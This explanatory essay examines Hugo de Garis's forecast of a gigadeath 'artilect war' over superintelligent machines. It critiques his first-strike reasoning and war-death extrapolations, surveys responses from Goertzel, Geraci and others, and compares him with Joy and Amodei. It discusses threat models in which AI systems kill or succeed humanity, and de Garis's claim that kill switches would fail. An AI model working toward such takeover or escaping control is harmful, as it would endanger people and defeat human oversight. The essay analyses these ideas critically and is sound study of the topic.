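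The votes may even be evidence against a war. De Garis noticed that most people he spoke to felt torn, and that only a minority clearly belonged to one camp. This suggests that his audiences split evenly because their members had mixed feelings, not because they formed two hostile camps. People with mixed feelings tend to look for compromises and are unlikely to join a war of extermination.

Finally, a forecast with many steps is usually less certain than it feels. De Garis called the war "almost certain", yet he also presented his story as only a sample of what might happen. If, for illustration, each of the six steps had a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. He anticipated this objection by arguing that many different routes lead to the same war. That would help his case if the routes were independent, but they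 all require large numbers of people to prefer killing to every other way of stopping the machines.

### Would a first strike make sense?

The Terrans' reasoning can be tested with a simple illustration. The death tolls are invented, and the calculation counts only people now alive. Suppose there is a probability r that artilects will kill all eight billion of us, and that a successful strike would remove this danger for good. Doing nothing then costs r × 8 billion expected deaths. If the strike is sure to succeed and kills 10 million people, it breaks even when

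r = 10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 per cent

Anyone who cares only about the number of deaths and puts the risk of extinction above 1 in 800 would therefore have a reason to strike. De Garis had this calculation in mind when he wrote that Terrans would sacrifice a few million Cosmists to save billions of people.

But he didn't predict a war that kills 10 million. If the war kills four billion, the break-even risk is 4 ÷ 8, or 50 per cent. It rises further if the Terrans have only the 50-50 chance of winning that de Garis gave them. In that case the war costs four billion lives, and half the time the four billion survivors still face the artilects:

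8r = 4 + ½ × 4r, so r = 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67 per cent

| Deaths in the war | Break-even risk if the strike is sure to work | Break-even risk if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.125% | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 67% |

De Garis thought the risk from artilects might be remote, and a remote risk is far below 50 per cent. The death toll he predicted therefore undercuts the motive he gave the Terrans. He noticed the irony, writing in the draft that humanity would nearly kill itself off to avoid the risk of being killed off, but he treated this as a tragedy rather than a reason to doubt the forecast.

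#### Could the Terrans miscalculate?

The Terrans might start the war because they expect it to be small. In the 2008 paper, they intend to kill only millions, "or at least that is the Terran plan". Governments have underestimated wars before, as in 1914, when many leaders expected a short one.

This is the most plausible way to defend the argument, but it conflicts with another part of the scenario. De Garis needs the Cosmists to be well armed, because otherwise the war would be a massacre of a small group rather than a conflict that kills billions. He also has each side follow the other's arguments closely, so the Terrans would know that the Cosmists had prepared a devastating counterattack, and this ought to deter them. De Garis compared the standoff to the balance of nuclear terror between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted for four decades without a nuclear war, despite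 some very close calls.

#### Counting future generations

The break-even risk is much lower if extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who would have been born later. Suppose humanity would otherwise produce another 800 billion people, a hundred times the present population. A war that kills four billion and leaves the rest to recover would break even at an extinction risk of 4 ÷ 808, or about 0.5 per cent.

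A Terran who reasons this way has a motive again, but a war with plagues and nuclear weapons might itself end humanity, and even a small chance of that would now count heavily against it. Cosmists can use the same method. If one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, it far outweighs 800 billion future humans, so the result depends on which side assumes the larger number.

#### Fear without arithmetic

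People at war may not calculate at all. De Garis thought passions would run higher than in any earlier conflict because the survival of the species had never been at stake.

From the 1950s onwards, millions of people thought that nuclear weapons might wipe out humanity. They had much the same motive as de Garis's Terrans, and the scientists who designed the bombs could be identified and found. But the opponents of nuclear weapons marched, lobbied and sometimes damaged equipment rather than trying to exterminate the physicists.

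De Garis's comparison with self-defence also leaves out milder options. In his example, a burglar has already begun to kill your family. The law in most countries excuses killing only when a threat is immediate and nothing less will stop it, and a research programme that might become dangerous in 30 years meets neither condition. Even a government that decided to use force could attack machines instead of people. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor and killed about a dozen people. Terrans would have similar targets if, as de Garis expected, large organisations built the artilects.

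### Where the figure of billions comes from

In February 2001, de Garis wrote that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the 20th century, in wars, purges and genocides. He extrapolated to the late 21st century, assuming the weapons of that time, and arrived at billions of dead, or "gigadeaths". By 2008 he had raised the 20th-century total to about 300 million without explaining the change.

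Neither total can produce the forecast by itself, because a trend requires more than one number. The graph in the 2008 paper plots individual wars. De Garis gives one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and "billions" for the artilect war.

He didn't print a formula, but it is easy to see what the graph implies. From about 1810 to 1942, the toll rose 50-fold if the lower figure for the Second World War is right. Growth at the same rate for another 148 years, until 2090, multiplies it by about 80:

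50 million × 50^(148 ÷ 132) ≈ 4 billion

This matches his forecast, but the result depends heavily on the starting figures. Many historians put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million, so the table also includes a starting figure of five million.

| Napoleonic Wars | Second World War | Implied toll of a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 4 billion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 17 billion |
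| 5 million | 50 million | 660 million |
| 5 million | 100 million | 2.9 billion |

One of these results exceeds any likely population of the Earth, and another falls well short of gigadeath. The result also depends on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, about as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. Adding it to the graph removes most of the rise between 1860 and 1918.

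Population growth also accounts for part of the trend. The Second World War killed between 2 and 4 per cent of the people then alive. A war that killed the same share of ten billion people would cause 200 to 400 million deaths, far fewer than the billions de Garis expected.

#### What statisticians have found

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb analysed violent conflicts over the past two thousand years in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They found no clear trend in the time between very large conflicts. The sizes of wars are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. A trend line through three or four famous wars therefore means little, because the next large war could be far smaller or far bigger than the last.

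But Cirillo and Taleb also concluded that the average toll in the historical record understates the true average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that most periods don't contain one. They argued against the popular view that the relative peace since 1945 proves a lasting decline in violence.

Statistical studies of war since the work of Lewis Fry Richardson in the mid-20th century suggest that wars with ten times as many deaths are very roughly three times as rare. If a war with at least 50 million deaths happens once a century on average, one with at least a billion would be about four times as rare, which gives a chance of roughly 20 per cent in any given century. For four billion deaths, the chance would be about 12 per cent. These rough estimates rest on very few large wars and cover wars with any cause. They are alarming, but they don't support de Garis's claim that gigadeath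 is the normal size of a major war.

He could have made a better argument by pointing to existing weapons. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. A war that kills billions is therefore already possible with 20th-century technology. But this only shows how deadly a war could be. It doesn't make a war over artilects more likely, and it gives everyone a strong reason to avoid one.

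### Could the camps avoid a war?

De Garis wrote in 2001 that he saw "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war". Other people suggested several.

#### Leaving the Earth

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected advanced machines to move into space. According to Finney's summary, Moravec thought this would bring a period of stability, because the machines would leave the Earth alone for some time while their abilities matured. De Garis instead expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and the Cosmists to develop weapons as fast as they could.

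De Garis thought distance wouldn't make the Terrans feel safe, because an artilect built in the asteroid belt could still come to Earth. This is a fair reply to the idea that emigration would remove the danger, and even Moravec expected the calm to be temporary.

Distance would nevertheless make a first strike much less attractive. De Garis himself pointed out that colonists in the asteroid belt would have plenty of warning of a missile and could escape to other asteroids they had prepared in secret. The Terrans would probably miss some of them, and the survivors could retaliate against a planet with billions of people. If the Cosmists managed to leave, the Terrans' best option would usually be to watch them and negotiate.

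#### Merging with the machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge gradually with their technology, which would blur the line between the camps. He and de Garis discussed the future of machine intelligence in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, with Kurzweil as the optimist and de Garis as the pessimist. An audience member from the University of Melbourne similarly wrote to de Garis that he thought people would come to accept artilects as "one of us" and might find that a human body was not so important to being human.

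De Garis called this naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. Many people would refuse, and they would fear those who accepted. By his figures, even a cubic millimetre of atomic-scale circuitry, small enough to inject into the brain, would have billions of trillions of times the brain's processing capacity. Someone with this implant would be an "artilect in human disguise". Terrans would find this more frightening than an obvious machine because they couldn't tell who had one. He imagined a mother who gives her baby the implant and finds that she has in effect killed it, since almost none of its thoughts are human any more.

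De Garis was right that people would not all change together, but his example jumps from an ordinary brain to one at the limits of physics. Implants have so far done modest things, such as restoring some hearing to deaf people, and hardly anyone regards the patients as aliens. If the changes arrive in small steps, there may be no point at which a Terran can say that a neighbour has stopped being human. Unequal access to better implants could cause resentment and political conflict, but most societies with large inequalities in wealth, education and health have not resorted to extermination.

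#### Would the builders attack first?

Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer who embraces Cosmism as a kind of religion, was confident that Cosmists wouldn't start the war. *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (Abbott, 2012) quotes his reasoning. Prisco believed that education and civilisation were gradually making people gentler, and gave our kindness to animals as an example. He imagined that the Cosmists would go to the stars and leave behind an embassy to help any Terrans who wanted to follow.

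Abbott liked the idea of the embassy but disagreed with the argument for it. He replied that the present age has the largest meat industry in history, and that most people avoid killing animals only because slaughterhouse workers do it for them. He thought the last few centuries gave people plenty of reason to fear those who act in the name of progress.

Abbott's reply weakens Prisco's claim about kindness, but de Garis's forecast doesn't depend on which of them is right. In his scenario the Terrans attack first, so even gentle Cosmists would not prevent a war unless they gave up building artilects. De Garis expected the Cosmists' leaders to be ruthless men who would sacrifice a billion lives for one artilect. Such fanatics could exist, but he offered no evidence that they would lead a movement that also included ordinary engineers and investors.

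#### Is it all science fiction?

Some researchers didn't take the scenario seriously enough to answer it in detail. According to the profile *Hugo de Garis*, Chris Malcolm, who wrote the essay "Why Robots Won't Rule the World", dismissed the forecast as "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had caught the media's attention. The profile also counts Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics professor, as a critic because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare".

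Warwick's phrase is not clearly a criticism, since a nightmare can come true. De Garis reported that he asked Warwick in 2000 which side he was on, and Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver, and the exchange reminded him of the early debates among Russian revolutionaries about their country's future government, which he thought had led to the civil war after 1917.

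The comparison leaves out most of what happened between the debates and the war. Russian intellectuals had argued about politics for decades, but the civil war broke out only after three years of world war had ruined the army, the economy and the state. De Garis made a similar leap when he compared the artilect question to the dispute over who should own capital. That dispute did contribute to revolutions and wars that killed millions of people, but the two most powerful opponents, each armed with thousands of nuclear weapons, never fought each other directly.

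Malcolm's remark doesn't refute the forecast either, because a story can resemble science fiction and still describe a real danger. De Garis anticipated the charge and invited readers to judge for themselves whether his scenario belonged in Hollywood. The better objection is that he wrote it as a novelist would, with each event making the next more dramatic and nobody successfully negotiating, compromising or losing interest.

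### How does the forecast compare with politics up to late 2026?

De Garis expected a vigorous debate among intellectuals between 2000 and 2010. In 2012 he predicted that species dominance would be a mainstream issue by 2014. Danaylov explains that de Garis was counting on two films, one for which he was the technical consultant and Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse*. Spielberg shelved his film in 2013, but 2014 was still a decent guess. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.

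| What de Garis expected | Situation in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers raise the alarm first | Largely correct |
| Machines that converse well make the public uneasy | Largely correct, and the machines arrived early |
| Business and military rivalry drive development | Largely correct |
| Cosmist, Terran and Cyborgist parties dominate politics | Has not happened |
| The United Nations bans machines above a certain intelligence | Has not happened |
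| A purge, followed by war | Has not happened, but he expected it only after 2050 |

Companies, investors and governments are the main promoters of advanced AI, and they usually talk about growth, medicine and national security, not about building gods. Some supporters of "effective accelerationism", an online movement that began in 2022, come closer to Cosmism because they welcome the idea that machines may succeed us. But de Garis was right that money and military rivalry would be enough to drive the technology forward without many true believers.

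The opponents are also a mixed group. Some fear extinction, while others object to job losses, the use of artists' work or data centres' electricity use. They have overwhelmingly used peaceful methods, including petitions, lawsuits, lobbying, protests and proposals for new laws. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it.

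Many people don't fit into one camp. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies continued to build more capable systems. De Garis was himself a builder who warned the public. His scenario assumes that such people will eventually have to choose a side, but so far they have mostly argued about safety tests, regulation and the speed of development. These are questions of degree, on which compromise is possible.

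#### Has there been violence?

Violence against technologists is older than the current debate. Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs and injured 23 others, including a computer scientist. Abbott reports that in 2012 Prisco described more recent attacks on scientists as possibly the first shots of a Terran resistance. Abbott worried that such talk would encourage a crackdown on anarchists. He also thought that anyone who ignored the harm technology does to people would see the attackers as merely irrational.

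These attacks resemble the "frenetic fringe" in de Garis's second step, and more could follow as the machines improve. But individuals or small cells carried them out, and they didn't grow into a mass movement. As of October 2026, no army of Terrans exists, and no government has gone to war to stop another from building advanced AI.

In the most serious rivalry between states, both sides want advanced AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China because it wants to stay ahead, not because it wants nobody to build the technology. De Garis foresaw this competition, and it could contribute to a war, but not the war between Cosmists and Terrans that he predicted.

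The closest real counterpart to his Terran argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an international ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it, even if this raised the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky believes that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which puts his estimate of the risk above the 50 per cent threshold in the earlier illustration.

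His proposal still differs from the Terran plan, because he wanted states to enforce an agreed rule against buildings and equipment, not to exterminate the people who disagreed. But it raises the problem in de Garis's scenario that deserves the most attention. If most countries agreed to a ban and one powerful country refused, the others would have to decide whether to use force, and they might believe they had little time to do it.

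## Why did he keep building what he warned against, and how was the warning received?

De Garis kept building because he wanted artilects to exist. He also thought the danger was decades away and other people would build the machines if he didn't. His warning brought him years of press and television coverage but had little visible effect on AI research. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, took it most seriously. A later survey of AI risk listed him among the people who would accept human extinction.

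### Which side was he on?

In his 1989 essay, de Garis described the two camps without joining either. He later recalled taking neither side for about ten years, until friends told him it was hypocritical to ask humanity to choose when he wouldn't. He had made up his mind by January 1997, when Leitl posted a note in which de Garis wrote, "I guess deep down (and in the long term), I'm a Cosmist."

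In the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. He explained that a complete Cosmist would build brains quietly and say nothing about the risks.

De Garis's fear was partly personal. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and his wife had survived because someone handed her to a stranger on a railway platform in Brussels when she was five. He wrote that he would be proud to die as the "father of the artificial brain" but was horrified that history might call him the "father of gigadeath". He had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. He asked whether he would be a worse monster than Hitler or Stalin if his work led to a war that killed billions.

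He also asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that his work would lead to billions of deaths. His "cold Cosmist side" would go on, because the fate of one species on one planet doesn't matter on the scale of the universe, but his human side found the idea repulsive. He called the question hypothetical and concluded that he would have to learn to live with the dilemma. He was still building at the time, so leaving the question open meant continuing the work.

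### What did he want people to do?

De Garis thought brain builders had a moral duty to warn the public, because they would be the first to know how fast the machines were improving. He used a doubling series to explain why the warning should come early. A quantity that starts at 0.1 reaches only 12.8 after seven doublings, but seven more take it past 1,600. People who wait until the growth is obvious may therefore have little time left.

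He called the period between the first signs of real intelligence and explosive growth the "climbing time". He estimated that the public and governments would need five to ten years to react, and he expected the climbing time to last at least ten years and probably several decades. He admitted that people who saw no intelligent machines might decide the researchers were crying wolf.

De Garis said that stopping research in 2001 would be "premature". He thought humanity should be ready to decide whether to proceed once artificial brains threatened to overtake people. In the draft, he predicted a worldwide ban on artilect research after a series of accidents, but he did not recommend one. When readers suggested safeguards such as kill switches, he explained why they would fail and offered no alternatives.

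He also listed eight ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe. In some, the artilects leave or die out, and in another the Terrans quickly kill all the Cosmists. None involves governments agreeing on a limit and enforcing it peacefully, or engineers learning to build reliably safe artilects. De Garis found all eight improbable and invited readers to send him a better one so that he could sleep.

De Garis had come closer to a political programme in his 1989 essay, when he still hoped that a world government could enforce a ban. He asked whether such a ban should last forever, and considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build artilects and "suffer the consequences". By 2001 he had lost faith in most of these remedies.

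That left a public debate followed by a decision. In the introduction and the replies to readers, where he speaks for himself, he doesn't say who should decide or how anyone would know that the time had come, and the only change he asks of builders in the meantime is to keep the public informed.

### Were his reasons for continuing good ones?

#### The value of artilects

De Garis kept building artificial brains mainly because he thought a universe with godlike minds would be far better than one without them. He described this as a religion and a lifetime dream, and hoped to be "the dream's prophet". He also admitted wanting to leave a mark after his death, as the pharaohs had with their pyramids.

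This reason explains his behaviour better than his others do, but it doesn't answer the Terrans' objection that other people never agreed to the risk. De Garis understood the problem, which is why he wanted the public to have a choice.

#### The distance of the danger

De Garis expected human-level AI to take decades, and thought that until then robots would relieve people of boring, dirty and dangerous work. This was a sensible reason to continue in 2001, when his group's small circuits endangered nobody.

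De Garis expected business and military rivalry to make artilects harder to stop every year, a process he called "creeping Cosmism". Every institution would want its computers to be a little smarter, and no single step would seem worth resisting.

If de Garis was right, stopping would have been easiest when he called it premature, and humanity might have had little choice left by the time he wanted it to decide. He could have replied that nobody would support a ban in 2001, when there was no dangerous machine to point to, and that a ban would have sacrificed useful inventions. But his forecast gave him a reason to ask for preparations while the industry was still small, such as agreed warning signs or a body that could inspect laboratories.

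#### The work of other builders

De Garis wrote, "Even if I fail to build an artificial brain, others will succeed." He thought only a police state able to search the homes of suspected Cosmists could stop the research.

People who work on dangerous technologies often argue that stopping would make no difference, and sometimes they are right. If a hundred equally good teams are working on a machine, losing one will hardly delay it. But de Garis also claimed to have founded the fields that made artificial brains possible. If he did, his contribution mattered a great deal, and he could not also claim that stopping would make no difference.

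He was also trying to speed up the competition he said made the research unstoppable. In the note Leitl posted, he offered to tell anyone from any country who seriously wanted to collaborate "everything that I know". He added that "playing with potential international rivalries only accelerates the rise of Cosmism" and said he was quite open about this. Four years later, he was still dreaming of national brain-building projects.

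### Was he a hypocrite?

De Garis said people often asked him why he kept building what he warned against. The rudest version he printed came from the *Crypt Newsletter*, which called him a "technoquack". It mocked him for warning the World Economic Forum in Davos about robots that would destroy humanity while he was building their brains and looking for a Hollywood agent. Some people told him he deserved to be killed if he persisted, and he replied that they were among the first Terrans.

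De Garis asked humanity to make a choice while he worked for one of the outcomes. This is a better criticism than calling him a hypocrite in the usual sense, because he didn't ask other researchers to stop. He also told people what he was doing, what he wanted and why it might be terrible.

De Garis complained that too many of the physicists who built nuclear weapons had their doubts only after the bombs had fallen. He mentioned Leo Szilard as someone who combined technical and political talent. But Szilard also acted on his concerns, urging other physicists in early 1939 to keep their results on chain reactions secret and organising a petition in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the bomb project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was no longer a serious competitor. De Garis had doubts much earlier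 than most of the physicists, but his doubts had less effect on what he did.

His reply to another reader, a former reporter, is more damaging. The reader worried that too many horror stories might persuade the public to ban AI research. De Garis called this good advice and compared himself to a reed that bends with the wind "so that my work continues". He said he would "perhaps" tone down the warning if public opinion became too negative. In this reply, at least, he put the research ahead of the debate, because a public that heard his warning and decided to stop the research would have been making the choice he said he wanted it to have.

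### Was the alarm a publicity campaign?

There are good reasons to suspect that the warning helped promote the project. His group had said that it chose a robot kitten partly to attract the media and future funding, and a machine that might lead to godlike intelligence is easier to promote than one that has evolved a timer. In an article for Times Higher Education shortly before he moved to Brussels, de Garis announced plans for a second machine that could handle a billion neurons. In the next paragraph, he warned that godlike brains might one day exterminate us.

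He was also an experienced campaigner. In the 1980s he had promoted "masculism", a movement against the expectation that men should support their wives financially. He invented a vocabulary for it, just as he later did for artilects, and counted more than 150 media appearances in half a dozen countries. He wrote that the experience taught him he could push a new ideology in the media. By 2001 he belonged to a small film company, Artilect Productions, that aimed to make a Hollywood movie about the war he predicted.

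But the warning is older than the project. De Garis published a version of it as the cover story of an AI magazine in the summer of 1989, when he had no brain-building machine to sell. As the former reporter had pointed out, warning of extermination was also not an obviously good way to raise money.

It also lost him some credibility. A literary agent told him that an early draft of his book was well written but "fantastical". De Garis spent about a year trying to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton ethicist, to write a book on artilect ethics. Singer replied that he wasn't sure whether to regard him as a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

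De Garis openly wanted attention because he thought a public debate required it. He also clearly enjoyed it, and listed his Guinness record and his invitations to Davos as reasons to take him seriously. He probably believed the warning and also used it to promote himself. It is harder to say whether the warning brought in money. He reported getting a million-dollar grant from the Brussels government in 2000 for an artificial brain to control a small robot, which suggests that the warning hadn't frightened off every funder, but not that it helped him get funding.

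### How did people react?

#### The press and the Extropians

Much of the surviving early reaction comes from the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would bring longer lives, greater intelligence and settlements in space. They were the readers most likely to welcome a Cosmist, but they also wanted to know whether his machine would work. Broderick, for example, went back to de Garis's website in December 1997 to see whether he was still on schedule.

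*Wired* brought the forecast to a much larger audience in 1997 with two pieces, "The Architect of Man's Demise" and "The Brain Builder". When Finney summarised the first for the Extropians that August, he described the future de Garis predicted as a more violent version of Moravec's. He noted that de Garis was still working on a million-neuron "milli-brain" and seemed to have "a ways to go before his machines take over".

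A Discovery Channel documentary dramatized de Garis's warning. Bryan Moss described it to the list in June 2000, in a post titled *Hugo de Garis*. In it, de Garis said that people often asked whether he was a Frankenstein, and answered, "Yes, I think I am." The film showed the atomic bomb, human skulls and a ruined world, and then de Garis looking serious beside his machine. He said that AI had more destructive potential than nuclear weapons. Moss disliked the comparison between intelligence and explosives.

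The film shows why press coverage did little to advance the debate de Garis wanted. It made him famous as a character, and viewers could enjoy watching a mad scientist without deciding whether he was right. De Garis was partly responsible because he had accepted the role.

He appeared in several later documentaries. Besides the BBC programme with Ray Kurzweil, they include *Transcendent Man* (2009), which is mainly about Kurzweil, and *Singularity or Bust*, which follows de Garis and Ben Goertzel in China.

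#### Goertzel's profile

Goertzel, who later worked with de Garis in Xiamen, wrote the profile *Hugo de Garis* while de Garis was at Starlab. In it, he mentions a colleague who had asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel answered that de Garis was certainly not crazy, although he was full of contradictions.

Goertzel admired the engineering but found the political forecast much less convincing. If there was another world war, he expected it to be about religion, money or national pride. He did think the conflict between supporters and opponents of AI was real and would become a large part of public life, mixed with more familiar disputes. That prediction has held up better than de Garis's forecast of a war between two armies. Goertzel also praised de Garis for facing the large moral questions when most researchers kept to narrow technical problems.

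The profile is sympathetic, but its writer was another builder who wanted powerful AI. It doesn't show how researchers who doubted the whole idea reacted, and most of them seem to have published no response.

#### The 2008 conference

In March 2008, de Garis presented the short version of his argument at a workshop in Memphis attached to the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Goertzel was one of the conference's organisers. The researchers in the audience thought such machines were possible and were willing to discuss the consequences. But they were then a small group on the edge of the field, so the invitation doesn't show that mainstream researchers had accepted his forecast.

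#### A religious apocalypse?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, discussed de Garis in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), alongside Moravec and Kurzweil. He argued that popular books about intelligent machines resemble ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in limited, mortal lives and expect history to end in a transformed world where minds have escaped the body's weaknesses. He also thought that such promises helped roboticists and AI researchers gain prestige and funding.

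De Garis supplied much of the evidence for this reading himself, and compared the likely spread of Cosmism to that of Islam and Christianity. But the reading doesn't fit perfectly, because ancient apocalypses assured believers that God would win and the faithful would be saved, and de Garis promised neither. He expected to die in his bed before the artilects arrived, and feared that the war would kill his grandchildren.

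Geraci's comparison helps explain why the story appealed to de Garis and his audiences. It does not show whether machines could kill people, because a forecast can have the structure of a religious story and still be correct.

#### Which half of the message survived?

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's review of proposed responses to dangerous AI, cites de Garis for the suggestion that the destruction of humanity might not matter, because the inhabitants of one planet are insignificant on a cosmic scale.

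This is a fair summary of his case for the Cosmists, but it leaves out the nightmares and warnings. He had spent years trying to raise the alarm, yet the survey used him as an example of people who weren't alarmed enough. Declaring himself a Cosmist had made it easy to portray him that way.

More people now publicly defend views similar to de Garis's. In 2023 the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who later shared a Turing Award for his work on machine learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession". He argued that people should prepare for machines to succeed them instead of resisting it. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI writer and podcaster, held a gathering in San Francisco about building a "worthy successor" to humanity.

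They may not have come from de Garis. Sutton's talk quoted Moravec, who had described intelligent machines as humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988), a year before de Garis wrote his essay. Goertzel took the title of *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) mainly from Russian thinkers who had developed a philosophy of space travel and immortality, now known as Cosmism, around the beginning of the 20th century.

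De Garis's clearest influence was on a fairly small circle. Goertzel worked with him, Giulio Prisco used his names for the two camps, and Geraci and the 2015 survey discussed his book.

### How does he compare with other builders who gave warnings?

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that individuals or small groups would soon be able to cause enormous destruction with genetic engineering, robots or microscopic machines, especially if their creations could copy themselves. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, with inspections to verify that scientists complied and an ethical code for them modelled on the Hippocratic oath.

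Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Anthropic develops the Claude models, which are among the most capable AI systems in use. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that progress needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

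| | De Garis, 2001 | Joy, 2000 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | A machine that evolved small neural circuits | Operating systems and networking software | AI models in wide use |
| Feared | Extermination, or a war over artilects, probably after 2050 | Self-copying organisms, robots and tiny machines within decades | Loss of control, biological weapons and seizures of power, possibly within years |
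| Proposed | A public debate, then a decision | Giving up the most dangerous research, with inspections | Outside evaluators, a coordinated pace and international cooperation |
| Own work | Continued, and planned a machine 1,000 times as powerful | Continued, but said he would have to stop if he came to think it harmful | Continued, with evaluators inside the company |

Goertzel thought de Garis's contradictions were "far worse" than Joy's, because Joy worked on software that was only indirectly related to the technologies he feared. This is true of their intentions, since de Garis was trying to create the danger he warned about. But he didn't get close, and his machine never ran a brain. Joy's software helped build the modern computer industry, so he may have contributed more to the danger without intending to.

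Amodei is in a harder position than either of them, because his company builds the systems he is worried about and earns money from them. Anthropic usually defends this by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. This resembles de Garis's claim that others would succeed if he failed, and it faces a similar objection, that another strong competitor can make everyone move faster. But de Garis's argument gave him no reason to build differently from anyone else, while Anthropic's also depends on the company doing something its rivals would not, such as better safety research or stricter testing, and outsiders can check whether it does.

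The proposals also differ in whether anyone can check compliance. An evaluator can tell whether a company has given access to its models, and an inspector can find a forbidden laboratory. De Garis's debate had no such test, so nobody could have said whether he had done what he owed in return.

Amodei has also tried to quantify the danger, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Nobody can verify the number, but it shows the public how worried he is, which de Garis's phrase "may be remote" did not.

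De Garis gave his warning more than a decade before Joy and 37 years before Amodei's essay, but neither man appears to have got the idea from him. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil and discussed Moravec's work at length. In April 2000, Douglas Hofstadter chaired a public discussion at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity. The speakers included Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec, but not de Garis.

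The influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom on the concerns of today's AI companies is more clearly documented than that of de Garis. In 2015, for example, Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had read on the subject. The book treats controlling a superintelligent machine as a technical problem that researchers might solve in advance. De Garis had dismissed that possibility, which left researchers who shared his fear with very little to work on.
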